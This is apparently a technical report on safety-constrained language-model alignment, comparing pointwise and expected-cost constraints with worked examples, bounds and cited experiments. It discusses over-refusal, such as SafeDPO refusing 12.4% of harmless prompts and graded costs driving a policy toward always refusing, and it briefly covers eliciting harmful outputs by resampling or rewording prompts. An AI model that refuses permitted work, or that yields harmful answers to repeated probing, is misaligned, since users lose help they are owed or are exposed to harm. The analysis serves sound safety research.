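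The pointwise constraint's reduction in the optimal objective grows slowly as safe responses become rarer. If the reward tilt is safe 90% of the time, the reduction is about 0.1β. At 50% it is 0.7β, and at 0.1% it is 6.9β. The reduction is measured in the reward model's units, so its size is meaningful only relative to typical differences in reward.

Since q depends on β, raising β can either increase or decrease the objective value lost to the constraint. In the example, the loss is 1.77 at β = 0.1, 1.04 at β = 1 and 4.02 at β = 10. With a very small β, the unconstrained policy nearly always produces the response with the highest reward, so the loss approaches the reward gap between the best response and the best safe one, 3 − 1 = 2. With a large β, most of the loss comes from the divergence needed to remove the unsafe 30% of the reference policy.

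Across prompts, the pointwise constraint lowers the optimal regularized objective by the average of −β log q(x), and a few difficult prompts can account for nearly all of this loss. Suppose the reward tilt is safe 99.9% of the time on 99% of prompts but only 0.1% of the time on the other 1%. The average loss is then about 0.07β, and the difficult prompts contribute almost 99% of it. An expected-cost constraint would let the policy accept more harm on those prompts and compensate on others, which the pointwise constraint forbids.

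The pointwise constraint leaves the optimal objective value unchanged only if q(x) is exactly one. Tilting by the reward never reduces a positive probability to zero, so this requires a reference policy that never gives an unsafe response to the prompt. Language models give every string some probability, so the pointwise constraint binds on any prompt for which an unsafe response exists, whereas an expected-cost constraint can be slack.

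### Whether a safe response always exists

The truncated tilt requires q(x) > 0, so the reference policy must give safe responses positive probability on every prompt. If it gives them zero probability on some prompt, every policy that meets the constraint has infinite divergence from the reference policy there, and none has a finite objective. Kim and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that q(x) is at least some fixed δ > 0 for all prompts. If rewards are bounded, this assumption also ensures that the constraint lowers the optimal objective on any prompt by at most r_max − r_min + β log(1/δ).

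They consider the assumption mild because "a safe refusal can always be included." It is hard to dispute that a refusal has some probability, but that probability may be tiny, especially if developers trained the reference policy on examples that always comply. If the reference policy refuses once in a million responses, everything else it produces is unsafe and all rewards are equal, the constraint lowers the KL-regularized objective by 13.8β. Some common decoding settings also discard unlikely tokens, which could remove the refusal. A developer can fix both problems by mixing a small, fixed probability of refusal into the reference policy, which guarantees a δ of at least that size if the refusal is safe.

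A refusal may not always be safe, because cost depends on the prompt as well as the response. Dai and colleagues write that a model that refuses to answer "can be considered safe", although it may be unhelpful, and a plain refusal will usually pass their labeling test. But if a user says that a friend has taken an overdose, an annotator could reasonably mark a flat refusal as harmful, and the safe response would be to tell the user to call emergency services. Some safe response probably exists for nearly every prompt, but the same refusal won't be safe for all of them.

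Refusals that satisfy the constraint can also become too common. The truncated tilt multiplies the probability of a refusal, like that of any other safe response, by 1/q(x). On a harmless question with almost no unsafe answers, q(x) is close to one and refusals barely increase. The optimum therefore does not by itself explain why the trained SafeDPO model fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark. The pointwise constraint does not limit such refusals, but Hounie and colleagues cap the probability of refusal on every safe prompt in their version of the problem.

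### An average with a budget of zero

The pointwise constraint is formally a special case of the expected-cost constraint. Replace the cost c with the indicator cost, which is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. Its average over prompts and responses is the probability of an unsafe response. With a budget of zero, the expected-cost constraint becomes

E[ 1{c(x,y) > 0} ] ≤ 0

The average of nonnegative numbers is zero only if every number is zero, except in cases with probability zero. This condition therefore rules out every unsafe response to every prompt that the prompt distribution can produce. It does not constrain responses to prompts outside that distribution.

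The original cost with a budget of zero does not have this effect, because the negative costs of safe responses can offset positive ones. Averaging therefore makes the usual constraint permissive only if the score gives credit for extra safety or the budget is above zero.

A policy that gives only safe responses has a mean cost of at most zero, so it meets the usual constraint at τ = 0 but can violate it at a negative budget. In the example, the truncated tilt has a mean cost of −1.13, so it would violate a budget of −1.5 even though all its responses are safe. Meeting that budget would require refusing more often.

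Strict feasibility fails for the indicator cost with a zero budget because no policy has an unsafe probability below zero. If the reference policy can give unsafe responses, no finite multiplier produces the truncated tilt. The earlier derivation avoids this problem because it doesn't use a multiplier.

### An earlier framework for text generation

Khalifa and colleagues covered both kinds of constraint in 2020, in a framework that sets the averages of chosen features of generated text. They call a constraint "distributional" if it can set an average to any achievable number, such as one half, and "pointwise" if the feature is either 0 or 1 and its average is set to 1. For example, if the feature is 1 for texts about sports, every text must be about sports, because no text can score above 1 to make up for one that scores 0. If the feature is 1 for safe responses, the pointwise constraint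 is the indicator-cost constraint with a budget of zero.

The solution combines an exponential tilt with an indicator that removes forbidden texts. When all requirements are pointwise, every remaining text has the same feature values, so the exponential factor is constant and cancels in normalization, leaving only the indicator. If we take the reward tilt as the original model, the pointwise case gives the truncated tilt, and the distributional case gives the expected-cost optimum when the budget binds.

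The framework also allows both types of requirement at once, for example that every text be about sports and that half of them mention a female character. Some multipliers may then tend to infinity, and Khalifa and colleagues report that capping them at a large value gives a good approximation. Requirements can also be imposed in stages. Finding the closest distribution that meets the first set, and then the distribution closest to that one that meets the full set, gives the same result as imposing them all at once. A developer could therefore start from the truncated tilt and add a requirement on an average, such as mean length, without solving the safety problem again.

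*disco*, a software toolkit for these methods (Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman, 2023), gives the version for models that respond to a prompt. The target multiplies the model's probability by a 0-or-1 feature for each rule, so a response that breaks any rule gets zero probability. Several safety rules therefore combine into a single safe set, whereas each expected-cost constraint would need its own Lagrange multiplier.

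One of their experiments shows how far a trained network can be from its target. They required every text from GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, to contain the word "amazing". The target distribution satisfies this by definition, but only 57% of the texts from the best network they trained toward it contained the word. They reached 100% by adding a sampling step that discarded about nine in ten of the network's outputs.

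## How the multiplier sets strictness

Raising the multiplier λ never increases the expected cost. With the indicator cost, a short formula gives the λ that brings the probability of an unsafe response down to any target above zero. The KL term prevents any finite λ from bringing it to exactly zero. With the graded cost that Safe RLHF uses, a very large λ also suppresses safe answers that are less safe than a refusal.

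### Expected cost never rises with λ

The policy π_λ is the reference policy tilted by (r − λc)/β. Taking the logarithm of its formula and differentiating gives

d log π_λ(y|x) / dλ = −( c(x,y) − E_λ[c|x] ) / β

where E_λ[c|x] is the mean cost of the policy's responses to prompt x. As λ rises, a response becomes more likely if its cost is below the current mean for that prompt and less likely if its cost is above it. Weighting these changes by cost, summing over responses and averaging over prompts gives the slope of the expected cost:

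dC(π_λ)/dλ = −(1/β) E[ Var_λ(c|x) ]

A variance is never negative, so the expected cost never rises as λ increases. It stays constant only if, for each prompt, all possible responses have the same cost. Chittepu and colleagues rely on this monotonicity to find λ by binary search.

The probability of an unsafe response never rises either as the multiplier increases. Its slope is −1/β times the within-prompt covariance between the cost and the indicator of being unsafe, averaged over prompts. That covariance can't be negative, because every unsafe response has a higher cost than every safe one.

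The four-response example, with β = 1 and the original costs, shows both effects.

| λ | Refusal (cost −2) | Safe answer (cost −1) | Unsafe answers | Mean cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.5% | 30.8% | 64.7% | 0.93 |
| 0.302 | 9.4% | 47.5% | 43.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 25.2% | 62.9% | 11.9% | −1.00 |
| 2 | 51.5% | 47.3% | 1.2% | −1.49 |
| 3 | 74.7% | 25.3% | 0.09% | −1.74 |

The safe answer becomes more likely as λ rises to about 1, where the mean cost has fallen to −1, the same as the safe answer's cost. At higher λ, the safe answer's cost is above the mean, so it loses probability to the refusal.

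The slope of mean reward with respect to λ is −1/β times the covariance between reward and cost, so mean reward falls as λ rises only where more helpful responses also tend to be more harmful. That seems to be usual in practice. Huang and colleagues picked eight safety margins, computed the λ for each from the reference policy's samples, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model at each value. The models with larger multipliers were generally safer and less helpful, and their safety gains were close to the predictions from the dual function.

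Monotonicity also holds for best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest r − λc. With a fixed set of candidates, raising λ can only switch the choice to one with the same or lower cost. Chittepu and colleagues tested this on two 3-billion-parameter models. Mean cost exceeded the budget when λ was below the value they had computed, and stayed within the budget when λ was above it.

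When Chittepu and colleagues instead had GPT-4o-mini rate best-of-N responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, the ratings barely changed across λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. They attribute this to the judge, whose two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned reward and cost scores. That may well be right, but the guarantee covers only the cost in the formula, so another measure of harm need not fall with it.

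### The shadow price

The tilted policy π_λ maximizes J(π) − λC(π), where J is the alignment objective and C the expected cost. At a maximum, a small change to the policy leaves this difference unchanged to first order, so any change in J must equal λ times the change in C. If v(τ) is the best objective achievable with budget τ, then

v′(τ) = λ

Chittepu and colleagues call λ a shadow price because it measures how fast the objective would increase as the budget is loosened from its current level.

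In the example, the shadow price at a budget of zero is 0.302, so loosening the budget to 0.1 adds slightly less than 0.03 to the objective. The shadow price rises as the budget tightens. It is about 1 at a budget of −1 and 3 at −1.74, and it grows without limit as the budget approaches −2, where the model can only give the refusal.

The multiplier λ is the rate at which the objective falls as the mean cost is reduced. It starts at zero, so the first reductions barely lower the objective. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the mean cost from 0.93 to 0.58, but lowers the objective by only 0.017. A developer currently using the reward tilt can therefore gain some safety with very little loss in the objective, at least as measured by the learned scores.

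The multiplier has units of reward per unit of cost. If a developer multiplies every cost and the budget by 10, the correct λ is 10 times smaller and the policy is the same. A λ of 0.6 with one cost model can therefore be stricter than a λ of 5 with another.

The effect of λ also depends on the KL coefficient β. The safety penalty multiplies the reward-tilted weight of a response with cost c by exp(−λc/β), so the ratio λ/β determines how strongly cost reshapes the policy. For a given costly response, λ = 0.3 at β = 0.1 reduces that weight by the same factor as λ = 3 at β = 1. The final policies still differ because β also sets the strength of the reward tilt.

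### The odds of an unsafe response

For the indicator cost, the effect of λ has an exact formula. Consider one prompt, and let p₀ be the probability that the reward tilt gives an unsafe response. The penalty multiplies the weight of every unsafe response by exp(−λ/β) and leaves the weight of every safe response alone. Normalizing divides both groups by the same number, so it doesn't affect the odds, and

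p_λ / (1 − p_λ) = exp(−λ/β) × p₀ / (1 − p₀)

where p_λ is the probability of an unsafe response under the penalized policy. Now set p_λ to a target ε and solve for λ. Writing logit(p) for log(p/(1 − p)), the result is

λ = β [ logit(p₀) − logit(ε) ]

If the target is above p₀, the reward tilt already meets it and λ is zero.

In the example, p₀ is 0.647 at β = 1, and its logit is 0.60. The logit of 1% is −4.60, so a 1% target needs a λ of about 5.2. The table gives λ for two stricter targets and two other values of β.

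| Target ε | λ at β = 0.1 | λ at β = 1 | λ at β = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.2 | 5.2 | 38.9 |
| 0.01% | 2.7 | 9.8 | 85.1 |
| 0.0001% | 3.2 | 14.4 | 131.1 |

Each row cuts the unsafe probability by a factor of 100, which raises the required λ by about 4.6β, a small increase when β is small. At β = 0.1, the reward tilt is almost always unsafe, yet a λ of 3.2 is enough to reduce unsafe responses to one in a million. At β = 10, the reward tilt is unsafe only a third of the time, but reaching the same target requires a λ of 131.

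Because the formula also depends on β and p₀, a developer can't judge strictness from λ alone. A λ of 5 would leave about 1.2% of responses unsafe at β = 1 and 23% at β = 10. Even at a fixed β, the unsafe share varies from prompt to prompt, because every prompt has the same λ but its own p₀.

### SafeDPO's sufficient penalty

The odds formula explains each term of the bound that Kim and colleagues prove for the indicator penalty C:

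C ≥ r_max − r_min + β log((1−δ)/δ) + β log((1−ε)/ε)

The last term is −β logit(ε). Together, the other terms are an upper bound on β logit(p₀). This bound is reached when every unsafe response has the highest reward, every safe response has the lowest, and the reference policy is safe with probability exactly δ, the assumed minimum.

For the 1% target in the example, the bound is 3 − 0.85 + 4.60 ≈ 6.7, compared with the exact value of 5.2. The gap of about 1.5 is the same for every target, so the bounds for the other two targets are 11.4 and 16.0. A developer who used 6.7 would get an unsafe probability of about 0.2% instead of 1%. Unlike the exact value, the bound doesn't require knowing p₀, and it covers every prompt at once.

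Kim and colleagues' objective subtracts the penalty C from the reward before the KL term, so the optimal policy should contain exp((r − C)/β) for an unsafe response. The first displayed equation in their proof has exp(r/β − C) instead, but the following lines use (r − C)/β, so the final bound is correct. The two expressions are identical at β = 1, but at β = 0.1, the value used to train SafeDPO, using the first equation's version would make the sufficient penalty ten times too large.

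The same proof gives the distance between the finite-penalty policy and the truncated tilt. Kim and colleagues sum the absolute differences in probability over all responses and get exactly twice the finite-penalty policy's unsafe probability. Total variation distance is usually defined as half that sum, so it equals the unsafe probability. If the finite-penalty policy is unsafe one time in a million, the probabilities the two policies assign to any event, such as a refusal, differ by at most one in a million.

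### Why zero has no finite multiplier

The factor exp(−λ/β) is positive for every finite λ, so the penalty never excludes an unsafe response completely.

The dual function leads to the same conclusion. With the indicator cost and a budget of zero, it is, for one prompt,

g(λ) = β log( S + U exp(−λ/β) )

where S and U are the total weights of the safe and unsafe responses under the reward tilt before normalization. In the example S is 1.559 and U is 2.852. The slope of g is −p_λ, which is always negative, so g keeps falling. It is 1.484 at λ = 0 and 0.454 at λ = 5.2, and it approaches log 1.559 ≈ 0.444 without reaching it. That limit is the objective of the truncated tilt. The dual function therefore has the correct lower limit but no minimum, and a search over a bounded interval would always return the largest λ it was allowed to try.

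Strict feasibility fails at a budget of zero, so the argument that guaranteed a finite minimizer doesn't apply.

Removing the last of the unsafe probability lowers the objective very little, even though the shadow price becomes infinite. In the example, the best objective is 0.506 when the policy may be unsafe 1% of the time, 0.445 at 0.01% and 0.444 at zero. Between 0.01% and zero, the shadow price per unit of probability starts at 9.8 and grows without limit, but only 0.0001 of probability is left to remove, so the objective falls by about 0.001. Most of the loss from the pointwise constraint comes from removing the bulk of the unsafe responses, which a 1% limit would also require.

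### The KL term keeps unsafe responses alive

When strict feasibility fails, a finite multiplier may still exist, but it isn't guaranteed. Whether one exists depends partly on the regularizer, the term that penalizes distance from the reference policy.

The KL penalty changes at a rate of β(log(p/π_ref) + 1) as a response's probability p increases. This rate tends to minus infinity as p approaches zero, so no fixed multiplier λ can reduce p to zero.

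Without the KL term (β = 0), a finite λ is enough to remove unsafe answers completely, because the policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest r − λc. With the indicator cost, the severely harmful answer scores 3 − λ and the safe answer scores 1, so any λ above 2 removes both unsafe answers. The λ values in the β = 0.1 column, from 2.2 to 3.2, are already close to this threshold.

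Dropping the KL term has drawbacks, though. The policy then gives the safe answer every time instead of keeping a range of safe responses. The multiplier also no longer adjusts strictness gradually. At exactly λ = 2, the safe answer and the severely harmful answer tie, so every mixture of the two is optimal. Targets of 1% and 50% both correspond to λ = 2, so something other than λ has to select the mixture.

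Other regularizers can keep a range of responses and still produce exact zeros. Huang and colleagues show that their approach of finding λ first and then the policy extends to a family called f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. KL divergence is the case f(t) = t log t. Whether a finite penalty can exclude a response depends on the slope of f at t = 0. For KL this slope is minus infinity. For the chi-squared divergence, with f(t) = ½(t − 1)², it is −1, so a sufficiently low score can outweigh the benefit of keeping a response possible.

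*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives the exact optimum for a chi-squared penalty. Applied to a score s(x,y), it is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × max( (s(x,y) − ν(x))/β, 0 )

where ν(x) is a number chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The paper uses this penalty to protect against errors in the reward model, with no separate safety constraint, but the formula works equally well with s = r − λc. Any response scoring below ν(x) gets probability zero.

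In the example at β = 1 with the indicator cost, suppose that only the two safe responses keep positive probability. Their probabilities sum to one when ν ≈ −0.71. The mildly harmful answer is excluded if 2 − λ ≤ −0.71 and the severely harmful one if 3 − λ ≤ −0.71, so any λ of at least 3.72 excludes both. The resulting policy refuses 14% of the time and gives the safe answer 86%, close to the truncated tilt's 13% and 87%. A finite multiplier exists even though strict feasibility fails here, as it does with KL.

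However, the chi-squared penalty excludes responses for low scores of any kind. With λ = 0 in the same example, the refusal has the lowest reward, so it gets a probability of exactly zero. That could be a serious problem on a prompt where a refusal is the only safe response. Adding a KL term to the chi-squared penalty would prevent this, but it would also bring back the infinite slope, which would give every unsafe response a positive probability.

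A system that approximates the formula also may not reproduce its exact zeros. The sampling procedure in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* returns an unfiltered response from the reference policy if it rejects all its candidates, and that response could be unsafe.

### Where a large multiplier leads

With the KL term in place, as λ goes to infinity, only the lowest-cost responses to each prompt keep any probability, and their relative odds are those of the reward tilt. At finite λ, the penalty multiplies the odds of a response with cost c, relative to a lowest-cost response, by exp(−λ(c − c_min)/β), where c_min is the lowest cost for that prompt.

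With either the indicator cost or the rectified cost max(c, 0), all safe responses share the lowest cost of 0, so the limit is the truncated tilt. With the original graded cost, a response can be safe without having the lowest cost. The limit then keeps only the safest response (the refusal in the example), or several if they tie.

The three costs already differ at a moderate target. The table compares them at the λ that leaves 1% of responses unsafe, with β = 1.

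| Cost | λ | Refusal | Safe answer | Severely harmful answer | Limit for large λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indicator | 5.2 | 13% | 86% | 0.35% | Truncated tilt |
| Rectified | 4.8 | 13% | 86% | under 0.001% | Truncated tilt |
| Graded | 2.1 | 53% | 46% | 0.001% | Always refuses |

The indicator cost is the same for the mildly and severely harmful answers, so it lowers the probability of both by the same factor. The severely harmful answer therefore makes up about 35% of the unsafe responses at every λ. The rectified and graded costs nearly eliminate the severely harmful answer, so the remaining unsafe responses are almost all mildly harmful. This is an advantage if a developer has to accept some unsafe responses.

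The rectified cost gives only a small penalty to a response just over the safety threshold. If the mildly harmful answer had a cost of 0.01 instead of 1, reaching the 1% target would take a λ of about 476 instead of 4.8. With the indicator cost, a λ of 5.2 would still be enough. Both costs lead to the same policy in the limit as λ grows, but the rectified cost can approach it very slowly when many unsafe responses have costs just above zero.

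With the graded cost, the policy does not approach the truncated tilt in this example. At λ = 3, only 0.09% of its responses are unsafe, but it refuses 75% of the time, compared with 13% for the truncated tilt. Its objective is −0.55, while the truncated tilt achieves 0.44 with no unsafe responses. An indicator cost with λ ≈ 7.7 gives the same 0.09% rate of unsafe responses with an objective of 0.45.

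The refusal's cost is one unit lower than the safe answer's, so each increase of 1 in λ multiplies the odds of the refusal relative to the safe answer by e ≈ 2.7. With a graded cost, raising λ reduces unsafe responses, but it also makes the model increasingly likely to give the safest response rather than the most helpful safe one.

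## What each constraint says about a single response

If a model satisfies the pointwise constraint, any single response it gives is certain to be safe. If it satisfies only the expected-cost constraint, a user can infer at most an upper limit on the probability that a response is harmful. That limit applies to a prompt drawn at random from the population, so it may not hold for a particular user's question. Both conclusions assume that the cost is exact, which isn't guaranteed when the cost model is learned.

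### From an average to a probability

Markov's inequality converts a limit on an average into a limit on a probability. Suppose first that costs are never negative, as with the indicator and rectified costs. Every response with a cost of at least t adds at least t times its probability to the mean, and no response subtracts anything. If the mean is at most τ, then for any t > 0

P(c ≥ t) ≤ τ/t

For the indicator cost with t = 1, the bound is the constraint itself, that a response is unsafe with probability at most τ. For the rectified cost, a budget of 0.1 means that at most 10% of responses have a cost of 1 or more, and at most 2.5% have a cost of 4 or more. The budget doesn't limit how many responses are slightly unsafe, because every response could have a cost of 0.1.

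The Safe RLHF cost can be negative, so the argument needs a lower limit on it. Suppose that no response costs less than −M. Then c + M is never negative and its mean is at most τ + M. Applying Markov's inequality to c + M gives, for t > −M,

P(c ≥ t) ≤ (τ + M)/(t + M)

In the four-response example, the refusal has the lowest cost, so M = 2. With a budget of zero and t = 1, the bound is 2/3, or 67%, while the optimal policy is unsafe 43% of the time. The bound is higher because it applies to every policy within the budget, including one that refuses a third of the time and gives the mildly harmful answer the other two thirds, for a mean cost of exactly zero. If the budget is −1, the bound falls to 33% and the optimal policy is unsafe 12% of the time.

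The example has no costs between 0 and 1. If an unsafe response can have a cost just above zero, the bound on the share of unsafe responses is the limit as t approaches zero, which is 1 + τ/M for a budget τ between −M and zero. This is 100% at τ = 0, so the usual constraint with a budget of zero puts no useful limit on that share.

A negative budget helps, but not much if costs can be very low. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean cost of −12.50 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Safe RLHF, so M must be at least 12.5 on that scale. If M were exactly 12.5, a budget of −3 would guarantee only that no more than 76% of responses are unsafe. A larger M would weaken the guarantee, and if costs had no lower limit, there would be no bound.

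Trained models usually do better than these bounds. In the same measurements, 9.4% of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses had a positive cost. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with Safe RLHF had a mean cost of −6.92, also well below zero, but 23.3% of its responses were unsafe.

### Compensation within a prompt

Averages permit this because of compensation: very safe responses offset harmful ones. Peng and colleagues call it "safety compensation".

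Under the expected-cost constraint, lowering the cost of a safe response can make unsafe responses more likely, even on a single prompt. Suppose the refusal in the example had a cost of −10 instead of −2, with everything else unchanged, including the harm of the unsafe answers. With a budget of zero, the optimal policy now gives an unsafe answer 59% of the time instead of 43%, and the severely harmful answer 18% of the time instead of 8%. The multiplier falls from 0.302 to about 0.056 because even occasional refusals now offset a lot of harm. The truncated tilt would not change.

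This credit is hard to justify for the cost that Safe RLHF learns, which is roughly the log-odds that an annotator marks a response unsafe. Lowering a response's cost from −5 to −10 reduces the probability of an unsafe mark from about 0.7% to 0.005%, which makes almost no difference to a user. Yet in the average, that reduction offsets a response with a cost of +5, which an annotator would mark unsafe about 99% of the time.

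### Compensation across prompts

Peng and colleagues illustrate compensation with two prompts. A model's response to the first has a cost of −10, and its response to the second has a cost of 5. The mean cost is −2.5, so the model meets a budget of zero even though its second response is unsafe.

The harmless answers don't have to be exceptionally safe to offset a harmful one. Suppose a model receives twenty equally common prompts. It answers nineteen of them at a cost of −1 each, and it always gives a harmful answer, at a cost of 4, to the twentieth, a request for help with a violent crime. The mean cost is −0.75, and just four of the harmless answers are enough to offset the harmful one.

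An optimal policy will use this kind of credit when it is available. Suppose the four-response prompt is mixed with harmless prompts for which every response has a cost of −1. The reward tilt has a mean cost of 0.93 on the four-response prompt, so the overall mean falls below zero once harmless prompts make up slightly more than 48% of the mix. The constraint then stops binding, λ falls to zero, and the four-response prompt gets the unconstrained policy, which is unsafe 65% of the time. A developer could therefore make the safety constraint inactive by adding enough harmless prompts, such as recipe requests, to the training prompts.

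Peng and colleagues observed something similar when they trained a model whose mean cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the expected-cost constraint did not make it safer, but penalizing the rectified cost instead reduced the number of unsafe responses. This fits the theory, since a slack constraint does not penalize the remaining harm.

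The indicator cost gives no credit for extra safety, so a very safe response can't cancel an unsafe one. But prompts with few unsafe responses still leave more of the budget for other prompts. If a prompt makes up a share w of all prompts, its unsafe responses contribute w times their probability to the overall mean. The constraint therefore guarantees only that

P(unsafe | x) ≤ τ/w

If an expected-cost constraint allows 1% of responses to be unsafe, the model can be unsafe at most half the time on a prompt that makes up 2% of all prompts. On a prompt that makes up 1% or less, it can be unsafe every time. Nearly every prompt that people write is rarer than that, so a user can infer almost nothing from the constraint alone about whether the response to a particular question will be safe.

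### One multiplier for every prompt

The optimal policy has more structure than the constraint requires, because every prompt shares the same λ. With the indicator cost, the policy divides the odds of an unsafe response by exp(λ/β) on every prompt. If the odds on a prompt start very high, they can remain high after this division.

At β = 1, reducing the unsafe probability on the four-response prompt to 1% requires a λ of about 5.2, which divides the odds of an unsafe response by 181. On a difficult prompt where the reward tilt is unsafe 99.9% of the time, those odds start at 999 to 1. The same λ reduces them to about 5.5 to 1, so the policy is still unsafe about 85% of the time. The table adds an easy prompt and two other values of λ.

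| Prompt | Unsafe under the reward tilt | λ = 2.3 | λ = 5.2 | λ = 11.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0006% | 0.000001% |
| Four-response example | 64.7% | 15.5% | 1% | 0.002% |
| Difficult | 99.9% | 99.0% | 85% | 1% |

The first of these λ values comes from a population in which 99% of prompts are like the easy one and 1% are like the difficult one. The reward tilt is unsafe on 1.1% of responses overall, so a budget of 1% binds, and λ = 2.3 meets it exactly. The resulting policy is still unsafe 99% of the time on the difficult prompts.

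About nine tenths of the reduction in unsafe responses comes from the easy prompts, where the policy already has plenty of safe responses and removing the unsafe ones lowers the objective only slightly. On the difficult prompts, the reward-tilted policy rarely gives a safe response, so making it safe would take a large shift and lower the objective much more. An optimizer with a single overall budget therefore reduces harm where doing so lowers the objective least, which is often not where a user is in most danger.

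Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to the Lagrangian method partly for this reason. They write that developers would have to tune the multiplier separately for each prompt, which they consider tedious for a large model. They also point out that the usual guarantees for such training hold only on average over the training steps, and that developers can't average a large language model's weights across steps to benefit from those guarantees, so the final model might exceed even the overall budget.

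A separate limit for each prompt is one constraint of intermediate strictness. The truncated tilt needs no multiplier and never produces an unsafe response to any prompt in the table.

### When the mix of prompts changes

The expected-cost constraint averages over a particular distribution of prompts, usually the one used in training, but users may send a different mix. If the difficult prompts in the last example rise from 1% to 10% of the total after release, the share of unsafe responses rises from 1% to 9.9%, even though the policy has not changed.

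For the indicator cost, if no prompt becomes more than k times as common as it was in training, each prompt's contribution to the average grows by at most a factor of k, so the unsafe share is at most kτ. Here k is 10 and the bound is 10%, very close to the actual figure. The bound doesn't cover prompts that were absent from training.

When costs can be negative, the mean cost can also rise because the harmless prompts, whose negative costs offset positive ones, have become less common. In an equal mix of the four-response prompt and the harmless prompts with a cost of −1, the reward tilt has a mean cost of −0.03. If the four-response prompt's share rises to 60%, the mean cost becomes 0.16, which exceeds a budget of zero.

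Chittepu and colleagues warn that their computed λ may be sensitive to a mismatch between calibration prompts and deployment prompts. They suggest resampling the calibration set many times, computing λ for each resample and using one of the higher values. They haven't analyzed this method theoretically. Resampling should help if the calibration set is small and noisy, but it can't add kinds of prompts that the set never contained.

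A developer can also choose the mix of prompts deliberately. Dai and colleagues changed theirs at the start of each of their three training rounds, and from the second round they added prompts that researchers had written to attack the current model. A limit on average cost is harder to meet when many of the prompts are dangerous than when they are everyday requests, so this probably made their constraint stricter in practice. The threshold was −3 in both the second and third rounds, but because the prompts had changed, the requirement was not quite the same.

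The pointwise constraint doesn't depend on the mix of prompts, because it requires every response to every prompt to be safe. The truncated tilt also extends to new prompts, as long as the reference policy can give a safe response to each.

The loss in helpfulness, however, depends on the mix of prompts. At β = 1, when the share of difficult prompts rises from 1% to 10%, the truncated tilt's average loss in the objective rises from about 0.07 to 0.69, although every response is still safe.

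### Repeated use

A small probability of harm per response can become a large one over many responses. If each response is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one unsafe response in n is

1 − (1 − p)^n

After three rounds of Safe RLHF, annotators marked 2.45% of the model's responses on Dai and colleagues' evaluation set as harmful, down from 53.08% before training. If each response independently had a 2.45% chance of being harmful, a user would be more likely than not to see a harmful response within 28 responses, and the probability over 100 responses would be about 92%. Ordinary users would probably face a lower rate, because the evaluation set contains many prompts written to provoke harm.

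The calculation applies to a user who draws a new prompt from the same population each time. If a user instead sends one randomly chosen prompt 100 times, the probability of at least one unsafe response depends on how the 2.45% average is distributed across prompts. If the model is unsafe 2.45% of the time on every prompt, the probability is again 92%. If it is always unsafe on 2.45% of prompts and never on the rest, the probability is only 2.45%.

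Real models fall between these extremes. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five safety-trained models on 313 plainly harmful requests, without jailbreaks. For each request, they first generated one response by always choosing the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 responses at random.

| Model | Harmful in the single response | Harmful at least once in 10,000 |
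| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If Llama-3.1-8B had a 1.6% chance of harm on every request, 10,000 samples per request would almost certainly include at least one harmful response to each. But 26% of the requests produced none, so the risk varies a lot between requests. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also have the same score on the single-response test but differ by ten percentage points after repeated sampling. An automated judge decided which responses were harmful, and with 10,000 samples per request, even rare mistakes could raise the repeated-sampling figure.

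Developers face the same arithmetic on a larger scale. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response. The expected number of harmful responses is one a day, and the probability of at least one on a given day is about 63%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of varied requests. They found that the highest probability of a harmful response to any single query grows predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast risks at up to a thousand times the scale of their tests.

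People who want a harmful answer can try again. Under the expected-cost optimum with a budget of zero, the model gives the severely harmful answer to the four-response prompt 8% of the time, so nine attempts are more likely than not to produce it at least once. The truncated tilt assigns that answer zero probability, so retrying never produces it.

They can also change the prompt. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that if training makes a behavior rarer without removing it, some prompt can bring it back, and longer prompts can do so with higher probability. The proof assumes that the model is a mixture of a well-behaved part and a distinguishable badly behaved part, which may be only roughly true of real models. It also doesn't apply to a policy that meets the pointwise constraint on every possible prompt, since that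 policy has no unsafe behavior to bring back.

### When an average is the right target

The pointwise constraint depends only on whether a cost is above zero, so it can greatly lower the objective to avoid a tiny harm. Suppose a prompt has two responses, equally likely under the reference policy: a refusal with a reward of 0 and a cost of −1, and a very useful answer with a reward of 5 and a cost of 0.01. With β = 1, the truncated tilt always refuses, which lowers the objective by 5.0 from its unconstrained optimum. The expected-cost optimum with a budget of zero gives the useful answer 99% of the time and lowers the objective by less than 0.001. If the cost of 0.01 represents a trivial risk, such as sound medical advice that a careless reader could misapply, the expected-cost policy seems clearly better.

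For some harms, the total is what matters. A model that answers a million questions about household repairs will contribute to some minor accidents, and a safety agency would reasonably want to limit their number. The expected total is a million times the mean harm per response, so limiting the mean limits the expected total. With that many responses, the actual total will usually be close to the expected one if the harms are largely independent and no single one is enormous.

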